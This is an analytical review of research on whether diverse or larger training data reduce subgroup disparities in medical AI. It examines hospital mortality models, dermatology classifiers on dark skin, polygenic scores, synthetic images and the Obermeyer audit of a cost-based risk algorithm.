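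*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) used the same 12 hospitals but focused on subgroups. The researchers started with 1,000 training patients from one hospital and added either 1,000 patients from another hospital or only that hospital's patients from one racial group. At hospital 458, every added hospital improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost every one reduced it for patients whose race the database records as "Other".

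They then tested two common rules for choosing which hospital's data to add. One is to pick the hospital that most increases a subgroup's share of the training data, and the other is to pick the one with the most patients from that subgroup. With logistic regression, neither the change in share nor the number of added patients was significantly related to the subgroup's accuracy. Similarity between the two hospitals' patients from that subgroup did not predict it either.

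The study is too small to rule out a benefit. Hospital 199 has 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a random test set of 400 would include about seven, and one changed prediction would change the accuracy for Black patients by about 14 percentage points. Repeating the test with different added hospitals does not solve the problem of so few Black patients. At hospital 167, for instance, all 11 added hospitals raised the overall AUROC and lowered it for Black patients. If the same few Black patients were in the test set each time, these results are closer to one observation than to 11.

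One exception supports the case for representation. With an LSTM, a neural network that reads each patient's measurements in order, all three rules were significantly related to accuracy for Black patients. Adding data greatly improved accuracy for this group at hospitals 199 and 338, which have 42 and 41 Black patients. A shortage of data should matter most at hospitals with so few Black patients, but accuracy measurements are also least reliable there. The result held for one racial group in one of three types of model, so it could be due to chance.

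Tan and colleagues report a similar lack of correlation in MIMIC-IV, where they treated elective, emergency and urgent admissions as separate sources. However, their tables seem to pair each group's share with accuracy figures that another table lists for a different group. For example, Black patients' accuracy appears beside Asian patients' share. Pairing the figures correctly for Black patients gives a correlation of about −0.25, which still gives no sign that a larger share helped. But this correlation is based on only nine combinations, and the urgent admissions included just 17 Black patients.

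### Matching how often a subgroup's patients die

Tan and colleagues argue that a different quantity, the mean discrepancy, explains which additions help. It is the difference between the share of a subgroup the model predicts will die and the share who actually die. When adding a hospital's data reduced this difference, the model's accuracy for that subgroup tended to rise.

Part of this relationship follows from arithmetic. A model makes two kinds of error, missed deaths and false alarms:

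error rate = (missed deaths + false alarms) ÷ patients

mean discrepancy = difference between missed deaths and false alarms ÷ patients

The mean discrepancy cannot exceed the error rate, which is one minus accuracy. Suppose 10 of 100 patients die, and a model flags four of them and nobody else. Its error rate is 6%, because it misses six deaths, and its mean discrepancy is also 6%, because it flags 4% of patients when 10% die. When a model misses deaths but raises few false alarms, the two figures are nearly equal, so they rise and fall together. A correlation between them is then little help in deciding which data to collect.

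Matching the death rate does not guarantee good predictions either. If 10 patients died and the model instead flagged 10 who survived, its mean discrepancy would be zero, but it would make 20 errors.

The proposed rule is to choose the hospital that most reduces the subgroup's mean discrepancy. To apply it, a developer must already have each hospital's data, train a model with each one, and know which test patients died. A developer with all of that could instead choose the model that is most accurate for the subgroup. The correlation also doesn't show that a hospital with a death rate similar to the subgroup's would be a good choice, because the rule depends on the model's predictions, not the added hospital's death rate. A better test would choose the hospital using one set of patients and measure the benefit in another.

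Tan and colleagues also tried recalibration, which adjusts a model's risk scores to match observed death rates without reversing the order of any two patients. They fitted the adjustment to 200 patients kept out of training. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, median and worst hospital for each subgroup.

| Added hospital | Black | Black, recalibrated | Other | Other, recalibrated | White | White, recalibrated |
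|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

According to the paper's text, combining data selection with recalibration gave the highest best-case results and better worst-case results, but its figures show this only for White patients. For Black patients, recalibration worsened both the best and worst cases, although both differences are within the study's margins of error. For the "Other" group, it increased the worst-case loss from 3.4 to 13.0 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. One likely reason is that at nearly all of these hospitals, most of the 200 patients were White, and only a small share of the 200 would have died. An adjustment fitted to so few deaths may work only for the majority group.

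The paper's other main conclusion, that choosing good data matters more than recalibrating, relies on an uneven comparison between the best added hospital without recalibration and the worst added hospital with it. The best of a dozen noisy results will usually beat the worst of a dozen, even if the hospitals differ only by chance. The median gain without recalibration was about one percentage point, which is a better guide to what a developer could expect from an arbitrary hospital.

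### Training together without sharing records

Hospitals that cannot share patients' records can still build a model together through federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes to the model to a coordinator, which combines them into the next version. This removes one of the main obstacles to larger datasets, but the hospitals' disease rates, equipment and labelling errors still affect what the model learns.

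*FairFedMed* (2025) distinguishes site fairness, which means that a model works equally well at every hospital, from group fairness, which means that it works equally well for every demographic group. Suppose two hospitals each have 80% White and 20% Black patients, and a model's accuracy at both is 84% for White patients and 64% for Black patients. Its overall accuracy is 80% at each hospital, so it achieves site fairness despite a gap of 20 percentage points between groups.

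*FairFedMed* reports that most research on group fairness in federated learning has used non-medical tasks, and it aims to provide the comprehensive medical benchmark the field lacked. Federated training may well help small subgroups by learning from data at hospitals that would never release their records, but a study that reports only equal results across hospitals has not tested whether those subgroups benefit.

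### Models trained on whole populations

National registers come closest to testing the claim directly because they leave out few people. In *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland*, Vabalas, Hartonen and colleagues (2024) used records of 5.4 million residents to predict who would die within a year. The records went back up to 50 years and covered diagnoses, medicines, income and welfare benefits. The model had an AUROC of 0.944 when tested on deaths in 2020, compared with 0.897 for a model that used only age and sex.

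The model did best for young women and worst for older men, and it performed unequally for disadvantaged groups. Underrepresentation can explain little of this, because the register covers everyone who lived in Finland at the start of 2010 and their close relatives. The main people missing are probably later immigrants.

The results by cause of death also suggest that scarcity was not the main problem. How well the model predicted deaths from a cause had almost no relationship with how common that cause was. The average AUROC was 0.939 for deaths from disease and 0.761 for deaths from accidents and violence. Decades of health records contain a good deal of information about who is likely to die of dementia but much less about who will be in a car crash. The resulting error is noise, which data from more patients would not reduce.

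Some models trained on narrower groups have worked in other populations. *Medical history predicts phenome-wide disease onset* took models built from UK Biobank records and tested them on 259,234 members of the more racially diverse All of Us. It reports that such models can generalise across health systems and populations. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* trained a model called Delphi-2M on 400,000 UK Biobank participants and tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark. Delphi-2M predicted the rates of more than 1,000 diseases about as accurately as existing models for single diseases, but it had learned biases from its training data. Good average results in a new country are encouraging, but they don't show which patients there the model serves badly.

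Little has been published so far about how the largest recent model of this kind performs in subgroups other than children. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on Epic's Cosmos database. The new version includes 49 million people under 18. Its AUROCs for predicting new asthma in children, 0.742 to 0.785, were comparable to those for adults, but its AUROCs for sickle cell crises were lower in children (0.820 to 0.847) than in adults (0.915). The researchers did not train a version without children, so the study does not show how much including them helped. They say that performance across patient subgroups still needs validation.

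They also note that Cosmos consistently captures deaths inside hospitals and clinics but may miss deaths at home unless someone reports them later. A patient who died at home can therefore look the same in the records as one who stopped seeking care. If such deaths are more common in one subgroup, the model will underestimate that subgroup's risk.

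## Tests of adding missing groups in dermatology and genetics

The experiments on pooling hospital records gave mixed results, but most of the subgroups in them already had a fair number of patients. Adding missing groups is more likely to show a benefit in dermatology and genetics, because researchers in both fields built their models almost entirely on data from people of European descent.

### Skin cancer on dark skin

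Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, assembled the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset to test skin-cancer models on dark skin. They searched Stanford's records from 2010 to 2020 for photographs of lesions that doctors had biopsied. For each lesion on dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI), they looked for one on light skin (types I and II) with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age. The dataset contains 656 images: 207 of dark skin (48 malignant), 208 of light skin (49 malignant) and 241 of types III and IV (74 malignant).

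The researchers tested three models. ModelDerm's training images came from White and Asian patients, and the other two models' images came mostly from White patients. The table gives the AUROCs of all three models, and of the two besides ModelDerm after further training on DDI images. The researchers could not retrain ModelDerm because they had access only to its outputs.

| Model | Original test data | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, after further training | Dark skin, after further training |
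|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

At the thresholds chosen on the original data, DeepDerm found 34 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 11 of the 48 on dark skin. ModelDerm found 20 on light skin and 6 on dark skin. Both models also raised fewer false alarms on dark skin, so a lower threshold there would recover some of the missed cancers. It would help DeepDerm little, because that model ranked lesions on dark skin no better than chance.

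Skin colour accounts for only part of the models' decline. HAM 10000's AUROC fell by 0.20 on DDI's images of light skin and was another 0.15 lower on dark skin. The model was trained on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, whereas DDI consists of ordinary clinic photographs. Despite the matching, the types of cancer also differed: only 16 of the 48 cancers on dark skin were common types, compared with 42 of the 49 on light skin. When only common diseases were included, ModelDerm did about equally well on both (0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark). The other two models still did worse on dark skin, but with only 16 cancers those estimates are very uncertain.

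### What a few hundred images changed

This further training, called fine-tuning, adjusts a finished model on a smaller set of new examples. Daneshjou and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 60% of DDI, about 390 images, of which about 125 showed dark skin. They used another 20% to choose the best version of each model and the last 20% to test it, and repeated the process with 20 random splits. Both models then did at least as well on dark skin as on light skin, and neither got worse on light skin.

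This is the clearest success for the claim that more diverse data make medical AI fairer, though skin tone may not account for all of the improvement. The new images came from the same clinics and the same kind of camera as the test images, which should help with patients of any skin type. The gain on light skin is a rough estimate of that effect. DeepDerm gained 0.11 on light skin and 0.24 on dark skin, and HAM 10000 gained 0.02 and 0.20. The matching clinics and cameras probably don't explain the extra gains on dark skin, which were 0.13 and 0.18. Some of that extra gain may still come from learning the rarer cancers that were more frequent among the dark-skinned patients.

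Each test set also had only about 10 cancers on dark skin. The 20 splits reused the same 48 cancers, so they are weak evidence of how the models would perform at another hospital.

Daneshjou and colleagues also tried to close the gap without new images. They retrained DeepDerm on its original data with three methods designed to make models work equally well across groups, and its AUROC on dark skin stayed between 0.45 and 0.50. They took this as further evidence that the model lacked diverse data. But they grouped the images by source and diagnosis, not by skin type, so the test doesn't rule out that a method aimed directly at dark skin could work.

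### Why the biopsies mattered

Many skin models learn from labels that dermatologists assign by looking at photographs. To see how accurate such labels would have been, Daneshjou and colleagues asked three dermatologists to judge every DDI image as benign or malignant and took the majority view. According to the paper's table, the dermatologists recognised 84% of the cancers on light skin and 40% of those on dark skin. (The text gives 72% and 59%, but these figures don't fit the significance test beside them.)

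A developer who used those judgements as labels would therefore have recorded about 29 of the 48 cancers on dark skin as benign, compared with 8 of the 49 on light skin. This label bias is far worse than the mildest level Ceccon and colleagues tested, in which a fifth of one group's positive labels were false. Collecting more photographs of dark skin and labelling them this way would have trained a model to repeat the dermatologists' mistakes.

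With the biopsy labels, the fine-tuned models did better on dark skin than the dermatologists, whose AUROC there was 0.62. That comparison is a little unfair to the dermatologists, who in practice can examine the patient and ask questions. Relying on biopsies also leaves a bias in the dataset, because DDI includes only lesions that a doctor thought suspicious enough to biopsy and so omits any cancers that doctors overlooked.

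### Where skin models stand now

Later studies still often find a gap in performance between lighter and darker skin. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, combined six studies that reported results by skin type and found an average AUROC of 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. The setting mattered about as much, with AUROCs of 0.90 in specialist clinics and 0.81 for smartphone images. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that two image-reading medical models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, did worst on type VI skin, scoring 28.1% and 9.8%.

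General-purpose models may have a different problem, which is low accuracy across all skin tones. Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, gave an OpenAI model from December 2025 images of 460 biopsy-confirmed lesions, 92 from each of five skin-tone groups. They found no systematic decline on darker skin. The model correctly classified lesions as malignant or benign 63% of the time for the darkest group and 55% for the lightest. But its overall accuracy was 56%, and about half the lesions were malignant, so guessing would have done nearly as well. The researchers also found only six lesions on the very darkest skin in the whole dataset, so they merged them with the next category to form the darkest group.

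Low-cost models can do better than this on everyday skin complaints. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared three of them with dermatologists on 78 cases that patients photographed themselves. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the leading diagnosis of two dermatologists 29.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for a third dermatologist. About 18 of the 78 people reported skin of type V or VI, too few for a useful comparison by skin type.

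### Missing diseases

Some recent research suggests that dermatology models fail in new places mainly because the diseases there differ from those in the training data. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google model on about 2,250 cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. The model's errors were associated with the type of condition but not with age, sex or skin type.

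They then added a fifth of the new cases to the training data, chosen either at random or to favour conditions that had been scarce in the original data. They counted a prediction as accurate if the correct diagnosis was among the model's top three. On clinicians' photographs, accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.2% with the random cases and to 83.7% with the targeted ones. On patients' own photographs, it rose from 69.7% to 77.1% with the random cases and to 80.2% with the targeted ones. The choice of cases therefore mattered a good deal, at least for the clinicians' photographs.

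The finding about skin type is much weaker. Only 63 patients had skin of type V or VI, so the study could easily have missed a gap. The correct answers also came from a panel of dermatologists who looked at the images, so if the panel and the model overlooked the same illness on dark skin, the model's answer would have counted as correct.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two explanations. They froze a model trained to recognise skin cancers and three broader image models, then trained only a simple final classifier for each dataset. The cancer model's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across categories) was 0.62 on its usual images but 0.21 on SCIN, a collection of patients' photographs in which rashes and infections are more common than tumours. With seven categories, guessing would score 0.14. On DDI, the best and worst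 skin-type groups differed by only 0.10 to 0.18, and the cancer model did worst on the lightest group.

They conclude that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone. The drop on SCIN is convincing, but the test on DDI did not measure the effect of missing images of dark skin, because the final classifiers had trained on DDI images of every skin type. The small gaps are therefore to be expected from Daneshjou and colleagues' fine-tuning results. Each group also had only 55 to 77 test images, so the best and worst of the three groups would usually differ by chance.

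The two kinds of missing data often occur together. A clinic in a poorer country may see many patients with dark skin who have scabies or ringworm, but a dataset of photographs of light-skinned patients with suspected skin cancer lacks both dark skin and those diseases. Adding photographs of moles on dark skin would still leave out scabies and ringworm.

### How a polygenic score works

A polygenic score estimates a person's inherited tendency towards a disease or trait, such as diabetes or height, by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. It starts from a genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA of a large number of people to find variants that are more common in those with the disease. The study gives each variant a weight according to how much each copy seems to raise or lower the risk. People carry zero, one or two copies of a variant, so a new person's score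 is:

score = (weight of variant 1 × copies) + (weight of variant 2 × copies) + …

Someone with one copy of a variant weighted 0.3 and two copies of a variant weighted −0.1 would score 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Real scores may include thousands or millions of variants.

The weights come from genome-wide association studies, in which 95.2% of participants were European as of February 2023, according to *Ancestry, race and ethnicity*, a paper on the language of clinical genetics. A score built from European participants' DNA can fail in other groups even if every variant has the same effect in everyone.

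One reason is that variants differ in how common they are. If a variant has a frequency *p* in a population and each copy changes a trait by *w*, it accounts for this much of the variation in the trait:

variation = 2 × p × (1 − p) × w²

Suppose a variant has a frequency of 1% in Europe and 30% in part of Africa. It contributes about 0.02 × w² to the variance of the trait in the European population and 0.42 × w² in the African one, or 21 times as much, where w is the variant's effect on the trait. A European study could easily miss it, and the score would then omit one of the more important variants for the African population.

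The other reason is that people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so nearby variants are correlated. A study often identifies a harmless variant, or marker, because it usually occurs with a nearby variant that affects the disease. These correlations differ between populations. Suppose that in Europeans, 90% of DNA copies with the marker also carry the harmful variant, compared with 10% of copies without the marker. The marker then captures 80% of the harmful variant's effect, and the study weights it accordingly. If the figures in another population are 50% and 40%, the marker captures only 10% of the effect there, but the score still uses the European weight.

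### How much accuracy is lost, and how much comes back

The best-known measurement of the loss comes from Martin and colleagues (2019), who examined 17 traits such as body measurements and blood-test results. *Ancestry, race and ethnicity* reports that their prediction accuracy was 4.9 times lower in African populations than in Europeans and 2.5 times lower in East Asian populations. It also cites a study by Duncan and colleagues in which the typical effect of a score in people of African ancestry was 42% of its effect in matched Europeans. These losses are far larger than most gaps in the hospital experiments. They already affect patients, because some clinics use polygenic scores, which probably predict better for Europeans, according to *Genetic risk prediction in Hispanics/Latinos*.

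Geneticists have responded by recruiting more widely, as All of Us does, and by combining studies of several ancestries. According to *Selection, optimization and validation of ten chronic disease polygenic risk scores*, which describes a project to prepare scores for diverse US patients, accuracy falls with genetic distance from Europeans, and scores improve when researchers develop and validate them in people of several ancestries. This fits the claim about diverse data, but most of a gap can remain after an improvement. Suppose a score explains 10% of the variation in a trait among Europeans and 2% among people of African ancestry, about the ratio Martin and colleagues found. If new data raised the second figure to 5%, the score would become two and a half times as accurate for that group but would still be half as accurate as for Europeans.

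Recruiting more people may also fail to supply the missing information. In *Polygenic risk scores*, De La Vega and Bustamante (2018) describe another source of distortion in genotyping arrays, the chips that read a preselected list of variants. If the list omits variants that matter mainly in African populations, and the chip reads nothing closely correlated with them, using it to test another 100,000 people of African ancestry will not reveal those variants. De La Vega and Bustamante therefore call for unbiased genotyping as well as more diverse participants.

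### Synthetic images as a substitute

Developers can generate artificial images of patients from groups that are hard to recruit. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tested this with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. They trained the generator on real images, used it to produce equal numbers of images from each group while keeping each disease as common as before, and trained a diagnostic model with these images. For skin conditions, a mixture of 75% synthetic and 25% real images worked best.

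Their most striking result concerns sex, not skin tone. They trained a diagnostic model on a deliberately skewed set with at most 100 labelled images from one sex, then tested it on 6,639 images from Australia. Adding synthetic images raised the model's sensitivity for high-risk conditions by 63.5% relative to the baseline and made the gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller. Repeating the real images of the underrepresented sex, a much simpler remedy, narrowed the gap only slightly.

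The method also worked on chest X-rays. A model trained only on synthetic images derived from CheXpert had a 5.2% higher average AUROC on ChestX-ray14 than one trained on the real images, and its gap between the sexes was 44.6% smaller.

In the skin experiment, however, the scarce group was missing mainly from the labelled images. The generator was also trained on unlabelled images from the United States, Australia and Colombia, and the scarce sex was overrepresented in the Australian set. Its training data therefore probably included many real images of the group whose missing images it was supposed to replace. Such a generator is useful to a hospital with plenty of photographs and few specialists to label them, but less useful to one with no images of a group. The X-ray generator had no images from the second hospital, but CheXpert already contains X-rays of tens of thousands of women.

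Three dermatologists found only about half of 488 synthetic skin images good enough to diagnose. Their leading diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, close to the 54% that other dermatologists achieved on real images. The synthetic images therefore resemble what experts expect a condition to look like, but this is reassuring only if the experts are right. The labels in the skin data were expert opinions, not biopsy results. If experts had labelled many cancers on dark skin as benign, as they did with DDI, a generator trained on those labels could produce thousands of images of cancers when prompted for harmless lesions.

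A generator may have few images of a disease to learn from. In a 2023 preprint by Ktena and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper, the training data contained fewer than 50 images of melanoma, and experts had rated only five with high confidence. Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may copy biases, memorise rare cases or fail to produce some combinations of disease and group, and they recommend synthetic images only as an addition to collecting real ones. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review from October 2026, cites evidence that image generators can underrepresent dark skin and produce skin images that are unreliable for diagnosis.

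### What these cases have in common

The scarcity of these groups in the data is well documented. It is reasonable to infer that new data helped so much because the groups had been nearly absent, since the first few hundred examples usually help most. However, sensitivity fell only slightly when Ceccon and colleagues removed all images of dark skin from Fitzpatrick17k, which is some evidence against this explanation.

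There is also good evidence that the groups differ in what a model has to recognise. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, note that skin tone can change how a condition looks, and Daneshjou and colleagues mention that redness is hard to photograph on dark skin. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025), models trained on a single range of skin types generally did better than one trained on a balanced mixture, which is consistent with each range having its own visual signs. In genetics, populations differ in variant frequencies and correlations, which directly explains why weights from one population fail in another. Chest X-rays of men and women probably differ less in the signs of disease, which may be why balancing the sexes achieved so little.

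The labels were also fairly sound. Those in DDI came from biopsies, and most of the traits in Martin and colleagues' comparison can be measured with a scale, a tape or a blood test. The evidence that label quality matters is mostly indirect. Besides their own comparison with dermatologists' labels, Daneshjou and colleagues cite a study by Hekler and colleagues in which a melanoma model trained on dermatologists' labels did significantly worse than one trained on biopsy results. A direct test would fine-tune the same model on DDI twice, once with biopsy labels and once with dermatologists' labels, and compare the gaps. Polygenic scores for diseases are more prone to labeling errors than scores for height, because people with undiagnosed diabetes are counted as healthy in the genetic study.

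## Audits of records that measure care instead of illness

A health record contains only what doctors noticed, tested or treated. Two equally ill patients can have different records if one received less care. In the best-known audit of a medical algorithm, this difference produced a large racial disparity even though the data included thousands of Black patients.

### The algorithm that predicted costs

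US hospitals and insurers run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. These tools score about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the largest such tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had the algorithm's inputs and scores, as well as records of the patients' later health, which is unusual for outside researchers.

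The study covered insured primary care patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict total medical spending in the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

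The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The algorithm instead predicted spending, a recorded quantity that served as a proxy outcome because sicker patients usually cost more.

The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Their blood pressure was also higher, their diabetes was less well controlled, and their kidney disease and anaemia were more severe.

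The score could predict costs accurately but misjudge illness because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Even among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

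A comparison of average spending would not have revealed the problem. Average spending was higher for Black patients than for White patients ($8,442 a year versus $7,540) because Black patients had more illnesses (1.9 versus 1.2).

### Why more records would have repeated the error

Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses. One sees specialists regularly, and the care costs $12,000 a year. The other has trouble getting time off work and misses some of that care, so the cost is only $10,200. An algorithm that predicts next year's spending should give the second patient a lower score, even without data on race, because last year's claims already reflect the missed visits. Adding a million more pairs of patients like these would make the cost estimates more precise, but the second patient would still score lower. Recruiting more Black patients would not help either if their records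 showed the same shortfall in care.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3.7 million insured patients, about 74 times as many as in the hospital's data, and still found the bias. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a version that kept the same patients, inputs and training process but predicted a combination of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 illnesses, a reduction of 84%. Since only the label changed, this is strong evidence that the original label caused most of the disparity. The 84% figure probably overstates the improvement slightly, because the new label included health, which the test also measured.

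### How many more Black patients a better label would select

The audit's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Joel Bervell repeated it when he interviewed Obermeyer for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*. The 46.5% comes from a simulation. The researchers swapped White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic illnesses, and stopped when the patients at the margin were equally ill. A real algorithm could not do this, because the swaps used illnesses that doctors recorded in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

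Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest to see what a real algorithm could achieve. The models differed only in their labels. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed in roughly the top 3% by risk.

| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses |
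|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%, though the simulated change was much larger. The illness label was also nearly as good by the hospital's own standards, since the model trained on it captured almost as much of the avoidable spending as the total-cost model did.

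Black patients made up 11.9% of the observations, so they were overrepresented even among the patients selected by the total-cost model. Someone who only compared the programme's racial mix with the hospital's would have thought that Black patients were benefiting from the programme.

Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%.

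The new label is also flawed, because it includes only chronic illnesses that have been diagnosed. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than White patients despite being sicker, so they may well have had more undiagnosed illness. If so, the audit underestimated the disparity, and a model trained on diagnoses would still miss some of it.

Obermeyer and colleagues hoped that other manufacturers would make similar changes. In KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), Obermeyer discussed how much progress the industry had made since the audit.

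### More variables are not the same as more patients

A dataset can grow to include more patients or more facts about each patient. Chen and colleagues recommended adding facts, such as laboratory results, when a group's outcomes are hard to predict from the existing inputs. That advice depends on the label being sound. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show that an extra input can make predictions worse when the label is a proxy for the outcome of interest.

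Their theorem compares two models that predict the proxy, one of which has an additional input. Take a set of patients who look identical to the simpler model. It gives them all the same prediction, while the larger model gives them different ones. The effect on the average squared error, measured against the true outcome, is:

change in error = variance of the larger model's predictions − 2 × their covariance with the true outcome

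The covariance is positive if patients with higher predictions tend to have greater true need. If the label is the true outcome, the covariance equals the variance, so the change is negative and the extra input helps. If the label is a proxy and the covariance is zero or negative, the extra input does harm. Even when the covariance is positive, the extra input helps only if the covariance is more than half the variance.

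Suppose half the patients with the same diagnoses have good access to care and half have poor access. On a scale from 0 to 100, the patients with good access will have a true need of 50 next year and spending of 60, while those with poor access will have a true need of 54 and spending of 40. A model trained to predict spending from diagnoses alone predicts 50 for everyone, and its average squared error for need is 8. A model that also uses access predicts 60 and 40, which matches spending exactly, but its average squared error for need is 148, and it ranks the needier patients lower.

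The theorem is about ideal models, which predict the proxy as well as their inputs allow. Training on more patients brings a real model closer to that ideal, so more data cannot remove the harm. It might even increase the harm, since a flexible model can more easily detect faint signs of poor access in a large dataset.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset that imitates the statistical patterns in Obermeyer's original data, which Obermeyer's team released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 inputs, including age, sex, race and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model selected more of these high-need patients, and more Black patients, however many places the programme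 had.

Leaving out information made the selection both more accurate and more equal. The experiment removed past spending and all the demographic inputs together, so it does not show which of them caused the harm. Past spending is the most likely cause, because it best predicts future spending. The result is evidence against routinely giving a model every column in the database, but not against recruiting more people, because the researchers kept the number of patients fixed.

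They suggest collecting the true outcome for a small set of patients, even one too small to train on, and using it to decide which inputs to keep. If that is impossible, a developer has to assume how the proxy relates to the true outcome, and should check whether different assumptions would change the choice of inputs.

### When a new label also needed diverse patients

Obermeyer and four other researchers also looked for a better label for knee X-rays, in a study published in 2021. Black patients with osteoarthritis, a disease that wears away the joints, report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain may come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grading system may miss some of the damage. Researchers developed the standard grading scale, which runs from 0 to 4, decades ago in White British populations.

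The team used X-rays of 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network on 25,049 images to predict how much pain each patient reported in the knee, and tested it on 11,320 images from 1,295 other patients. As a secondary task, the network also learned to predict the radiologists' grades.

On a pain scale from 0 to 100, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. The gap was 9.7 points among knees with the same grade from a radiologist and 6.1 points among knees with the same network score, so the grades accounted for 9% of the disparity and the network's scores for 43%. The network's scores also accounted for more of the disparity by income (32% versus 16%) and by education (30% versus 8%).

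The researchers then tested whether the diversity of the training data mattered. They retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on five sets of the same size, from which they had removed other patients at random. The network trained without Black patients accounted for roughly 21% of the racial disparity, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grades did. The networks trained with Black patients accounted for roughly 44% on average, or 4.9 times as much as the grades.

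Diverse data therefore about doubled the benefit, but only because the label had changed. A network that imitated the radiologists perfectly would reproduce their grades, and so would account for 9% of the disparity however many Black patients it trained on. A network trained on reported pain without any Black patients would have accounted for about 21% of it. This is better evidence for diverse data than most of the hospital experiments provide, because the training set stayed the same size.

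X-rays can reveal a patient's race, so a network that recognised Black patients could predict more pain for them without finding any damage. The researchers showed that the network was not only recognising race, because its score still predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades among patients of the same race. Some of the 43% could still have come from this shortcut, however. A network trained without Black patients could not have learned the shortcut, which might explain part of the difference that the researchers attributed to diversity.

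Reported pain is an imperfect measure of the knee too, because factors outside the knee affect how patients perceive pain, as Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) note in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, a study of more than 50,000 X-rays from the same collection. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grades. That may be enough to compare groups, but it is a poor basis for decisions about one person.

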